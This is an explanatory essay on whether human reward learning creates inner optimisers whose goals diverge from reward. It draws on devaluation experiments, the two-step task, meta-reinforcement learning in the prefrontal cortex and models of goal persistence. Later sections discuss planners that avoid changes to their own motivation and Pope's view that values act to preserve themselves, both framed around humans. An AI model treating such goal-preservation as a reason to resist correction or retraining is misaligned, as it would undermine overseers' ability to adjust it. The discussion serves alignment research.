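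Rats typically press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but often keep pressing after very long training. In a gentler version of the test, people eat their fill of one food and then usually prefer the action that earns a different one. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) cites devaluation studies as evidence that animals can choose actions for their likely outcomes instead of only repeating what reward has reinforced. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes prevailing theories in which goal-directed choice depends on parts of the prefrontal cortex and the deeper circuits connected to them, while habits depend on regions further back or to the side.

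The result does not show a misaligned inner optimiser. The rat that plans adjusts when the pellets lose their appeal, so its behaviour follows current reward closely. The habitual rat works for food it no longer wants, but it isn't pursuing anything. A misaligned inner optimiser would keep seeking the pellets after they had become disgusting, and would find another way to get them if the experimenter took the lever away. The standard experiment does not test for that combination.

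### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues designed a test that could detect planning and repetition in the same person at the same time. Seventeen volunteers each made 201 pairs of choices for money while lying in a brain scanner. In each trial, the volunteer first chose between two Tibetan characters. This led to one of two coloured screens, where the volunteer chose between two more options, each with its own chance of paying out.

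Suppose the screens are pink and blue. The first character leads to pink 70 per cent of the time and to blue otherwise, while the second does the reverse. These odds stayed fixed, but the chances of a payout drifted slowly, so the volunteers had a reason to keep learning.

The useful trials are those with an unlikely result. A volunteer picks the first character, lands on blue against the odds and wins. Someone who repeats whatever paid will pick the first character again. A planner should become more inclined to pick the second, because it is the better route to blue. For example, if both screens seemed to offer a 0.5 chance of winning and the win raises the estimate for blue to 0.6, the two characters are now worth:

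First character: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Second character: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The volunteers used both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as simple reinforcement predicts. But the size of this effect also depended on whether the win had followed a common or a rare transition, which simple reinforcement can't explain. The reinforcement effect was positive in 14 of the 17 people and the planning effect in 10. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weights were 61 per cent for reinforcement and 39 per cent for planning. People also tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had been rewarded, which resembles the value-free habit signal in the tail of the mouse striatum.

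The scans showed that the prediction-error signal in the lower front of the striatum reflected planning as well as past reinforcement, and that it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices did. This was surprising because the standard account attributes that signal to a system with no model of the task's structure. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen and not dopamine directly, so the finding doesn't show what individual dopamine neurons were doing. But if a person's plans affect the signal that trains the striatum, the boundary between the outer optimiser and the inner one is blurred, because the planner would be influencing its own training.

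We can't infer much from the 39 per cent figure about how much people plan in general. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed in computer simulations that planning does not improve performance on this task, so volunteers had no financial reason to make the effort. The sample of seventeen people was also small. The experiment is good evidence that people can choose an action by working out where it leads, but it is not evidence of misalignment, because planning and reinforcement served the same goal of winning money.

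### Four hard cases

Applying the definitions to simple examples shows how much they differ. The last column uses Byrnes's definition, under which a system counts if it plans towards goals it learned from reward.

| | Searches using an explicit objective | Steers by feedback | Adapts with experience | Steered optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No |
| Habit of reaching for a light switch that has moved | No | Only in guiding the hand | No, though learning produced it | No |
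| Rule of repeating whatever last paid | No | Yes | Yes, in a minimal way | No |
| Chess player who searches for captures | Yes | Yes | Only if her play changes | Yes |

A thermostat has an explicit target, the temperature on its dial, but it never compares different ways of heating the house. An explicit objective is therefore not enough to meet the strict definition. A thermostat also isn't an inner optimiser under any definition that requires learning, because an engineer gave it both its target and its rule.

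A person who always repeats whatever choice last paid can look purposeful. In the two-step task, he might win as much money as a planner, and he would move on from an option that stopped paying. But he doesn't predict what any action will lead to. If someone told him that his favourite option now gave only worthless tokens, he would still choose it once more. His rule adapts his choices to rewards, so it meets the broadest definition of an inner optimiser, but it involves no goal beyond repeating what last paid.

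The girl who looks for captures meets the strict definition and is the most interesting case, because her objective may have diverged from winning. Her grandfather can check this with the logic of devaluation, by leaving his queen where she can take it and explaining that taking it will let him checkmate her on the next move. If she leaves the queen alone, capturing was only a rule of thumb for winning. If she takes the queen before he has finished explaining, it was probably a habit.

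She might instead understand him perfectly and take the queen anyway. If she then starts setting clever traps to win pieces in games she knows she will lose, capturing has become a goal in its own right, and she is good at pursuing it. The goal may still not have diverged from reward, because she may enjoy his reaction to losing his queen, and that could be more rewarding to her than a biscuit.

### Which definitions leave the question open

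If anything that steers by feedback or adapts to experience counts as an inner optimiser, people and mice trivially contain them, and this gives no reason to expect conflict with reward. If an inner optimiser needs one explicit objective that governs a whole life, people probably don't contain one, since their goals change with the situation and no known part of the brain stores such an objective. Byrnes's definition makes people optimisers by design but leaves open whether their goals match their rewards.

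Scholl's puzzle needs a definition between these extremes. From here on, "inner optimiser" means a process that compares options by their predicted results, pursues goals it acquired through learning, and can find new means when the old ones fail. It need not store its goals as a formula or be separate from the person's ordinary thinking. The two-step results make it likely that people do the planning this requires, at least some of the time. They don't settle whether reward learning created the planner or only gave it goals, or whether those goals can persist after the rewards that produced them are gone.

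## Does reward learning build a second learner in the prefrontal cortex?

Cells in the prefrontal cortex track an animal's recent choices, the rewards that followed and what each option is now worth. That is most of what a system needs to learn from reward. But under the standard theory, dopamine already produces this learning by changing connections, mainly in the striatum, so the brain seemed to have two systems for the same kind of learning.

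Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, over many related tasks, to become a second learning system. The trained cortex can then learn a new task of the same kind by itself, through changes in its activity rather than its connections. They call this meta-reinforcement learning. The paper prompted Scholl's question. If they are right, reward creates part of a person's ability to learn, as well as influencing what the person uses it for.

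### A network that learns with its connections frozen

The theory combines three assumptions, each of which had support before 2018. First, the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus that connect to it form a recurrent network, whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next. Second, dopamine adjusts the strengths of the network's connections according to the prediction error. Third, an animal faces a series of related tasks rather than a single task. Wang and colleagues showed in simulations that when all three hold, a second learning process can appear without anyone designing it.

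Their basic demonstration, which first appeared in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), used two slot machines. Each game lasted 100 pulls, and the machines' odds changed between games. Before each choice, the 48-unit network received its previous action and the resulting reward. An ordinary reward-learning algorithm adjusted the network's connections over 20,000 games. The researchers then froze the connections and gave the network 300 new games.

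The frozen network still learned within each game, trying both machines and gradually settling on the better one. It lost less reward to poor choices than two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index, which is mathematically optimal here. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. The published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what such a network can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

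A made-up network with a single unit shows how activity can do the work of learning. The unit's activity starts at 0. A positive value means "choose left", and a negative value means "choose right". After each pull, the network updates the activity by a fixed rule:

new activity = 0.8 × old activity + evidence

The evidence is +1 if the left machine paid or the right machine did not, and −1 if the right machine paid or the left machine did not. In this example, the network happens to start with the left machine.

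| Pull | Choice | Result | Evidence | Activity afterwards | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Nothing | −1 | −1.00 | Right |
| 2 | Right | Pays | −1 | −1.80 | Right |
| 3 | Right | Pays | −1 | −2.44 | Right |
| 4 | Right | Nothing | +1 | −0.95 | Right |
| 5 | Right | Nothing | +1 | +0.24 | Left |

One failure after two wins doesn't change the choice, but a second failure does. The number 0.8 and the rule for counting evidence stay the same throughout, so the network's wiring hasn't changed. Resetting the activity to 0 would erase what the network had learned about this pair of machines, but not its ability to learn about the next pair.

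Training determines the fixed parts. If the odds often changed, a number smaller than 0.8 would work better because old results would soon be out of date. Counting a failure on the left as evidence for the right makes sense only if one machine tends to be good when the other is bad. Wang and colleagues trained a network on pairs like this, in which the two machines' chances of paying always added up to 1, and it found the better machine faster than a network trained on unrelated machines.

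Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley published almost the same method in the same month, in *RL²*. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the recurrent network they trained earned 83.5 rewards on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The researchers then trained the same type of network to copy the Gittins player, and the gap closed. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward, and the slow learning process was what limited it.

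### Comparing the network with animals and people

Wang and colleagues ran six simulations of earlier experiments, always testing the network with its connections frozen. The first simulated an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets by looking at them, while the chance of juice from each kept changing. Both the monkeys and the network divided their choices roughly in proportion to what each target yielded. Individual units in the network carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value of the options, as cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex had.

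Another simulation tested whether the network adjusted how fast it learned. In the original experiment, human volunteers chose between two options whose odds were sometimes steady and sometimes volatile. They gave more weight to recent results during the volatile periods, when older results were a poorer guide to the current odds. The network was tested with odds that held steady for 100 trials and then swapped every 25, or the other way round. It also learned faster in the volatile periods, and about 37 per cent of its units tracked the volatility. Its estimated learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used to train its connections. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because one rate applies to connection strengths and the other to estimates of value. The faster rate also changed with the volatility while the connections stayed fixed, which is better evidence of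 a second learner.

The theory could also explain why dopamine signals seem to reflect more than an animal's direct experience of reward. In one experiment, monkeys looked at a target on the left or the right, and only one side brought juice. The rewarded side switched now and then. Once a monkey had discovered the change on one side, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other side, before it had tried that side again. A simple learner would have had to experience both changes. In the simulation, the trained network supplied the expectation used to calculate the prediction error, so the error also reflected whatever the network had inferred about the switch.

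Wang and colleagues found a similar result with the two-step task, which Daw's volunteers had performed in a brain scanner. Their version was designed for rats, and each first choice led to its usual second stage 80 per cent of the time. When an unusual transition led to a reward, the network tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would, even though its training algorithm only reinforced actions that had led to reward. The network's prediction errors closely matched a planner's (r² = 0.89) and had almost no relation to the part of a simple learner's errors that planning could not explain. Daw's volunteers had shown a mixture of planning and reinforcement, so on this task the network was more like an ideal planner than like people.

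The fifth simulation used the experiment that gave psychologists the phrase "learning to learn". In the 1940s, Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After six trials he replaced both objects and began again. Early in training, the monkeys needed several trials to find the right object, but after long practice they needed only one, because the result of their first choice showed which object covered the food. Wang and colleagues gave the network pairs of photographs on a simulated screen, and after training it also needed only one trial, even with photographs it had never seen. Only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and much of the difficulty was in learning to aim at the pictures.

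The last simulation modelled an experiment in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a little food and a lever that sometimes gave a lot. When experimenters blocked dopamine as a rat received food from one lever, it came to choose that lever less, and when they triggered dopamine after the risky lever gave no food, it chose the risky lever more. The usual interpretation is that the change in dopamine altered the connections in the rats' brains. Wang and colleagues instead gave their network the prediction error as an input, in place of the reward, and raised or lowered it. The network's preferences shifted as the rats' had, even though its connections were frozen. On this interpretation, dopamine both slowly trains the network and gives it information about what has just happened.

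All of this evidence comes from a model. Wang and colleagues treated the prefrontal cortex as one undivided network and aimed to reproduce the general pattern of each result, not its exact size. The network also completed a million trials of the two-step task before the test, thousands of times more than any of Daw's volunteers. The volunteers' decades of other experience may serve the same purpose as this practice, but the simulations cannot show that it does.

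### The dispute over what had emerged

In the 2020 LessWrong discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah found the result unsurprising, because any good player of such games has to use the outcomes so far. Duan and colleagues had made a similar point about their own method, in which the agent has to combine everything it has observed because the tasks change. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, says the objective implicitly requires exploration, because a network that must earn as much reward as possible over several rounds has to quickly identify the kind of task it faces.

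Scholl replied by citing similar work from OpenAI to support calling the learned process a reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right. The passage he credited to OpenAI comes from the 2016 DeepMind paper by Wang and colleagues. That paper calls the process "a full-fledged reinforcement learning algorithm" because it balances trying new options against using known ones and improves its choices from reward. The error hardly affects his argument, since Duan and colleagues also describe their network as containing a fast learning algorithm. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) is a little more cautious and describes the network as implementing something like a reinforcement learning algorithm.

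Shah seems right that the frozen network succeeds because of how the researchers set up the training. But if dopamine trains a recurrent network on related tasks, as the theory assumes, his argument is also a reason to expect a fast learner in people. His point mainly cautions against reading too much into the word "algorithm". The one-unit network above explores a little, updates an estimate and changes its choices, but it isn't dangerous.

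Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that behaviour doesn't reveal whether a network searches internally. In Wang and colleagues' version of the two-step simulation, for example, one of the two second stages gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and they occasionally swap. A network could track which stage is currently better and learn during training which first choice to make in each case. It would then behave exactly like a planner without working out where a choice might lead. The "planner" that Wang and colleagues used for comparison tracks only one hidden fact, which stage is currently better.

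Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, described the network's behaviour as an approximation to Bayesian inference, the method of updating probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose one slot machine pays 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and the player doesn't know which is which. Each win on the right or failure on the left multiplies the odds that right is the better machine by three. Each opposite result divides them by three. After the first three pulls in the table, the odds in favour of right are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. After the two failures, they are 3 to 1. Counting +1 and −1 without forgetting tracks these odds exactly, because each step of 1 stands for a factor of three. The one-unit network switched to left only because its factor of 0.8 made it forget, which would be a mistake if the machines' payout rates never changed.

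Later work supports Gwern's description. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the slow training reaches its optimum, the frozen network imitates the best possible Bayesian player. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* also notes a formal connection, in which training on many tasks gives the network its initial expectations about a new one. This doesn't contradict Scholl, because an efficient way of learning from reward can also be a form of Bayesian inference. But it does make the learner less mysterious, since most of what the network acquires in training is a set of assumptions about what its tasks have in common.

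### Tests in living brains

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for the two kinds of learning in mice. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Thirsty mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. On each trial, the apparatus loaded water into one spout with a probability of 60 per cent and the other with a probability of 10 per cent, or 52.5 and 17.5 per cent. The better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice became better at following the changes, so they were learning how to learn from recent rewards.

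To test whether this slow improvement needed changes in connections, the researchers gave some mice a protein that, when exposed to light, blocks a key step in strengthening them. They shone light on the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice in 30 daily sessions. Five treated mice and five control mice performed alike for the first five days. After that, the treated mice fell behind, both in choosing the better side and in using their reward history.

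They then trained another five mice to expert level without the light and switched it on in every other session. The light made no detectable difference, and the mice still followed the changes from trial to trial, although their orbitofrontal connections could no longer strengthen in this way. The brain cells appeared healthy in both experiments, so the treatment is unlikely to have simply damaged the slow learners.

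Activity in the same region was essential, however. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13 per cent of trials, expert mice made almost no use of past rewards on those trials and fell back on a preference for one side. Their use of past rewards largely returned on the following trials. Recordings showed that the region carried information about the value of the options until the next choice, and that its representation of value became more stable over training, as in the researchers' artificial networks.

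This is the best evidence for the theory in a living brain, because it separates learning to learn from the learning itself. But the treatment blocked only one form of connection change in one region, so expert mice might still have relied on fast changes elsewhere, for example in the striatum. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex shows that the mice needed its activity to use past rewards, but not that this activity stored that information. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* summarises the experiment as showing that learning within a session relied on recurrent activity in this region, which is plausible but slightly stronger than the results support. With only five expert mice, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

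Hattori and colleagues also did not manipulate dopamine, so their experiment doesn't show what trained the cortex. Wang and colleagues had proposed testing this more directly by disrupting dopamine bursts while an animal first learns a task such as the two-step task. They predicted that planning would then fail to develop.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, manipulated dopamine in mice that already knew a two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choices, but activating or suppressing dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome did not. This fits the idea that a trained brain can adapt without dopamine changing its connections after each trial. It fits less well with the last of Wang and colleagues' simulations, in which dopamine carries reward information to the network, though they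 had pointed out that the taste of juice could carry this information instead.

The model that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used to explain their result raises a bigger difficulty. In that model, the cortex learns to track the task's hidden state by predicting what the animal will observe next, and dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. A brain like that would have a fast learner in the cortex, but reward would not have built it. A child could learn which of two cupboards usually holds the biscuits by predicting what she will see when she opens them, even on days when she isn't hungry.

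A more recent model addresses what happens during a single decision. In earlier experiments, macaques chose between two pictures whose values they knew, and recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex alternated between the two values. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, published in April 2026, reports that a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning reproduces this pattern. The alternation looks more like a comparison of options than anything in the slot-machine games, so it bears on Hubinger's objection. But a model's resemblance to old recordings doesn't establish that reward taught the macaques to deliberate this way.

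Together, these experiments provide moderate evidence for a fast learning process in the prefrontal cortex that depends on slower changes in connections. The evidence that dopamine creates this process is weaker.

### Why a second learner need not have a second objective

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the learned algorithm can differ from the original "in arbitrary ways". They went on to describe differences in how quickly the network updates, how it explores and what it assumes about the task. These are differences in how it learns, though someone worried about inner misalignment could easily take the phrase to include its goals. Two learners can use different methods and still share a goal, as a driver who knows a city by heart and another who follows a satnav may both be trying to get to the airport on time.

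In the slot-machine games, there is little reason to think the network has a separate goal. The slow process adjusts the connections to maximise total reward. If it succeeds completely, the fast process makes the choices expected to bring the most reward, given what the network has seen. The 50-machine result shows that training can fall short of this, but earning 439 rewards instead of 464 probably just reflects weaker play rather than a different goal.

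Poor results in unfamiliar surroundings aren't enough to show that a network's goal differs from reward either. Suppose a network has trained only on pairs of machines in which one is good and the other bad, and it then meets a pair in which both are bad. It will treat each failure of the left machine as evidence for the right one, and it may switch back and forth without ever learning that neither is worth playing. If a third option paid a small, certain reward, the network could miss it. It would be acting on the false assumption that one of the two machines must be good, though an observer might think it had come to value the machines for their own sake.

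A second objective could arise in these networks in a less obvious way. Reward both adjusts their connections and reaches them as an input, and during training the two always agree. A network could therefore learn to pursue either the input number or whatever the number stands for, just as the maze agent could learn to pursue either red things or doors. The dopamine simulation separates the two by raising the input after a failed gamble, which makes the network gamble more. This result is ambiguous, because the network may be pursuing a high number for its own sake or using the number as evidence about which lever gives reward.

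To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to give the network reliable evidence that the number was false and a choice between the number and the real reward. None of the six simulations does this. They also offer the network only a few actions that it has practised many thousands of times, so they can't show whether it would find a new route to a goal if the old one were blocked. Both abilities are part of what "inner optimiser" means here, and people clearly have the second, as when someone whose train is cancelled takes a bus to a wedding instead.

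The mouse results suggest how a gap between an inner learner and the brain's reward signal could last for a while, if one ever opened. Expert mice changed their choices within a session, but the way they used rewards to make those choices had taken weeks to develop. If dopamine does train that slower process, the brain might correct a bad choice within minutes but take many days to correct a bad way of using rewards to choose.

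## How learned goals come apart from the rewards that taught them

Suppose a hermit keeps polishing his phrases because people once praised them, though he burns each notebook when it is full and expects no visitors. He knows he would be warmer and better fed if he spent those hours chopping wood and picking mushrooms. When his ink runs out, he works out how to make more from soot. He seems to be just what Scholl was asking about, a planner who finds new means when the old ones fail and gives up reward he could easily have.

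To explain him, we need to know why he came to care about phrases rather than praise, and why he still cares about them now that the praise has stopped.

### Proxies and misplaced credit

Praise often comes months after the writing that earned it. A brain that learned only at the moment of praise would struggle to tell which of many thousands of earlier actions led to it. Temporal difference learning handles the delay by spreading value backwards, from the praise to the finished page, and from the page to the neat phrase that improved it. The writer then values the phrase as a proxy, because it predicts reward.

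The formula does not by itself turn a proxy into a separate goal. Suppose a blank page has a learned value of 0.5 and a finished page a learned value of 1, with no discounting and no primary reward yet. Finishing a page produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Throwing it away and starting again produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The two errors cancel, so the writer gains nothing by repeating the cycle. Wanting a proxy for its own sake amounts to mistaking it for a primary reward. If the writer's brain treated every finished page as a primary reward of 1, she could keep gaining reward for the rest of her life by writing pages and throwing them away.

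Nobody has shown in detail how people come to make it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie complains that, for goals that aren't concrete, researchers still rely on the old behaviourist idea of chains of prediction leading to some innately rewarding event. He thinks people have to give meaning to many of their successes, and that the limits on their ability to do so are unknown.

A goal can also form around the wrong part of a situation. Whenever the hermit received praise in his old life, he had written a good phrase and a reader was present. Suppose praise is worth 1, and his brain predicts reward by adding one number for the phrase and another for the reader. Any two numbers that add up to 1 fit his whole history perfectly, but different pairs give different predictions for a good phrase written in the woods, where he has no reader.

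| Value credited to the phrase | Value credited to the reader | Prediction with a reader | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If both numbers start at 0 and the brain corrects them equally, they end up at 0.5 each. The result changes if he learned about one of them earlier. Perhaps his grandmother gave him a sweet whenever he made up a good line, so phrases already had a value of 1 when he met his first reader. The phrase then fully predicts the praise, which leaves no error to correct, so the reader's value stays at 0. In the same way, a rat learns nothing about a sound when a light already predicts its food. Two people with the same innate rewards can therefore end up with different goals because things happened to them in a different order.

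The innate rule for assigning credit may be very crude. *Shard Theory* gives an overview of a theory in which human values grow out of whatever patterns of thought reward has strengthened. It describes a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar sets off his reinforcement circuitry, which might then simply strengthen whatever had just changed in his brain. That would include the movement of his arm, but might also include the sight of a red wrapper or the sound of his sister laughing.

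The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that a person's values lie partly in how the mind divides up possibilities, not only in the rewards or expected values it attaches to them. These divisions could be another source of error. If the young writer's mind never separated "people admire this" from "this is good", praise would have raised the value of both, even if the mind calculated those values correctly.

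More experience often corrects misplaced credit, because the possible causes eventually occur separately. Solitude should be an excellent test for the hermit, since every day he has phrases but no readers, but it only helps if his brain records the result.

### What the innate circuits can detect

Reward and learned value also depend on different information. Learned value can draw on anything a person knows, while innate circuits can respond only to signs that evolution could specify in advance. A woman on a bumpy flight to visit her sister may know that the turbulence is harmless, but her innate reactions to falling still frighten her. The fear acts as a punishment for taking the trip, even though her plan to take it is based on better information than the fear is.

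Conversely, innate reactions can respond to things that the innate detectors could never find. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) imagines a supernatural being offering him a button that would kill a planet of peaceful aliens and give his spouse a small bubble tea. The aliens are too far away for him to see or hear, and nobody would find out. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant to him in the way that stubbing a toe is.

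This is odd if compassion starts with innate detectors in the brainstem for human faces, voices and touch, as Byrnes believes, because the aliens might have no faces and communicate by gurgling. He suggests that a learned predictor, one of his Thought Assessors, extends the reach of the detectors. When real people are present, the predictor learns to recognise the thoughts that go with them. When nobody is there, its learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds to those thoughts and can trigger the innate feelings by itself. People would then learn compassion in company without unlearning it when they are alone.

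Byrnes calls the account oversimplified, and Thought Assessors are still hypothetical. But if something like them exists, the thought of an appreciative reader might still give the hermit a little of the pleasure that real readers gave him, and years of solitude would not weaken it.

### Conflicts between innate rewards

Innate rewards often conflict, and behaviour that follows the one that prevails can look as if it goes against the whole reward system. *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (Berg, 2021) describes Jim, who has an innate dislike of bitter food but has learned to prefer a healthy diet that includes Brussels sprouts. In a comment on the essay, Martin Randall said he couldn't see how this showed inner misalignment.

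Randall seems to be right. If Jim loses 1 unit of reward from the bitterness and gains 2 from his wife's approval, eating the sprouts is the more rewarding choice. Avoiding illness in later life could also justify eating them, even without anyone's approval, though Jim would wait a long time for the benefit.

Conflicts are more likely to produce a divergence when thinking about an activity and doing it bring different rewards. The essayist Scott Alexander gives the example of studying Swahili. He enjoys the thought of studying it but not the work, so he intends to study and doesn't. His intention has no effect, so it hardly counts as a goal he is pursuing. But suppose a man acts on such an intention. He moves to a town where he has no friends, spends three miserable years on Swahili grammar, impresses nobody and never enjoys a conversation in the language. A pleasant thought has then led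 him into years of effort that bring him less reward than staying at home would have.

### How long a goal can last without reward

If each attempt to pursue a goal returns nothing, the prediction-error formula makes its learned value shrink by a constant fraction. For a learning rate α, the value after n unrewarded trials is

Vₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ V₀

Suppose the hermit's phrases start with a value of 1 and his learning rate is 0.1. After his first unrewarded phrase the value is 0.9, after ten it is 0.35, and after 22 it is 0.098. If he polishes three phrases a day, he would reach that point in just over a week. With a smaller learning rate, the decline would take longer.

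| Learning rate | Unrewarded trials needed to cut the value below a tenth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |

Real brains may unlearn goals more slowly than this model predicts. In the mouse experiments by Jeong and colleagues, a sound kept triggering dopamine well after the sugar stopped. Still, in the model any positive learning rate eventually wears the goal away, and a hermit has enough time for that to happen.

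Byrnes has proposed a rule under which few goals would survive without reward. If a person wants to do something, he suggests, then either doing it still tends to be followed within about a second by a primary reward, or the person is consciously doing it to get something else, as when someone goes upstairs for a sweater. On this view, the hermit must still be getting something from his phrases. Byrnes bases the rule on how he thinks the brain assigns credit. It would be hard to test because an experimenter would have to rule out every small private reward.

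The calculation also assumes that each trial returns zero. A goal that is never tested does not decay in this model, however many years pass, because n never increases. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but has never been there, so he has had no chance to be disappointed by it. A wish to take over the family farm or retire to the coast can survive for decades in the same way.

People can also avoid the check on purpose. Byrnes describes a man partway through a long disarmament campaign who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war. He turns down a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because losing his motivation would hurt the campaign. Refusing to have one's reward system stimulated directly is a more extreme example. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and expects it from any planner that understands itself and cares about the distant future.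 But he thinks the tendency is strong rather than inevitable, since people also welcome many changes in their desires and call them growing wiser.

Sometimes a person gets the relevant experience over and over and learns nothing from it. Byrnes discusses an idea that Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. Someone who is afraid of spiders meets a harmless one in the garden. Her brain predicts alarm, and the prediction itself sets off the alarm. In a simplified version of the formula, the outcome equals the prediction, so the error is zero:

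δ = r − V = V − V = 0

Someone with a fear of spiders could meet thousands of garden spiders without becoming less afraid, although carefully designed exposure therapy can help. A goal could persist in the same way if the thought of reaching it always produced the satisfaction the brain had predicted.

The hermit might be somewhere in between. Suppose that imagining an appreciative reader gives him a reward of 0.3 each time he improves a phrase. The value then falls towards 0.3 instead of 0:

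Vₙ = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ

After 22 trials it is still 0.37, and it never drops below 0.3. We could use the logic of outcome devaluation to test whether the hermit is writing for an imagined reader. If he became convinced that readers with good taste would find his style ridiculous, and then lost interest in it, imagined approval was probably keeping him going. If he didn't mind and kept writing, his goal would be much more independent of the praise through which he learned it.

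### Goals that make their own rewards

He might also get a reward just from doing what he set out to do. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested whether a goal can make a neutral outcome rewarding. They used behaviour, computer models and brain scans to study how human volunteers learned from secondary reinforcers, which are things people have come to value through experience, such as money. They compared this with how the volunteers learned from new images that counted as success only because they matched the volunteers' current goal.

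The volunteers learned in similar ways from both, and the new images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. Those who did better on a separate test of executive function, the ability to keep a goal in mind and act on it, tended to learn better from the images. While they pursued these goals, activity in the prefrontal cortex was more closely correlated with activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the hippocampus. McDougle and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex prepares the reward system to treat the goal as valuable. The correlations fit that explanation but can't show which region influences which, and brain scans of this kind don't measure dopamine directly.

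An earlier version of the paper, *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, emphasised that an arbitrary goal can give something value in a single step. By contrast, the light in the juice example needed dozens of trials to acquire nearly all the value of the juice. If a person can adopt a goal in a few seconds and get a reward signal for reaching it, many human goals may not need the long chains of prediction that Ainslie complains about.

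Whether this counts as divergence depends on what we include in the reward. Suppose that the total signal has an innate part and a part that the person's current goal supplies:

r = r_innate + r_goal

Someone who gives up a hot dinner to finish a jigsaw loses some innate reward, the kind that comes from food, warmth and so on, and gains some reward from her goal. Her goal has diverged from reward if we count only the innate kind, but she may be maximising the total.

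de Font Reaulx, in lecture slides from 2026, contrasts two theories that correspond to these choices. Nativists hold that all rewards are ultimately innate. On their view, science and love are merely means of activating innate reward circuits, an implication that many people find implausible. The alternative is that reward consists in satisfying the goals a person has acquired and wants for their own sake. That fits the experience of caring about science or love much better, but it makes divergence from reward almost impossible by definition. A man who ruins himself for a goal would be collecting his reward all the way down.

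The definition of primary reward used here allows at least two explanations for the value of the new images. Evolution might have given people an innate reward for reaching whatever goal they have adopted, just as young songbirds seem to have an innate reward for matching a song they had to learn. Completing the jigsaw would then bring primary reward. Or the volunteers might have learned, long before the experiment, that doing a task well leads to money or approval. The images' value would then be learned, and people might lose interest in such goals once success stopped bringing those rewards. McDougle and colleagues showed that a goal can quickly engage the reward system, but their finding doesn't explain why it can.

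Either way, the planner partly controls the signal that trains it. The two-step experiment by Daw and colleagues had already suggested that planning affects prediction errors in the striatum, and here the person's goal seems to determine what counts as success. If this control had no limits, people could never lose interest in a goal they kept achieving. But people get bored of jigsaws, so the innate part of the signal, or an innate limit on the part set by the goal, must eventually have an effect.

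### Do values act to preserve themselves?

Quintin Pope has made a much stronger claim about why learned goals persist. He argues that the brain is nowhere near aligned with its own reward system, and that most of its circuits are inner optimisers whose objectives include their own survival. The argument goes like this:

1. The brain slowly prunes circuits that it does not use.
2. Some circuits influence behaviour in ways that lead to their own further use.
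3. Those circuits last longer than circuits without such an influence.
4. An adult brain therefore consists mostly of circuits that behave as if they wanted to survive, including the circuits that hold the person's values.

On this view, a person's values are a kind of bargain. Pope imagines a woman who learned as a child that stealing is wrong, and who now considers utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness. Utilitarianism might allow her to rob a bank if the money would make enough people happy. Her older value could stop her from adopting the theory, limit it to other matters such as which charity she supports, or change it into a version in which people should follow useful rules, including "don't steal". Pope thinks this resembles how people argue about morality. It would also explain why childhood shapes values so strongly, since early values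 influence which later ones a person accepts.

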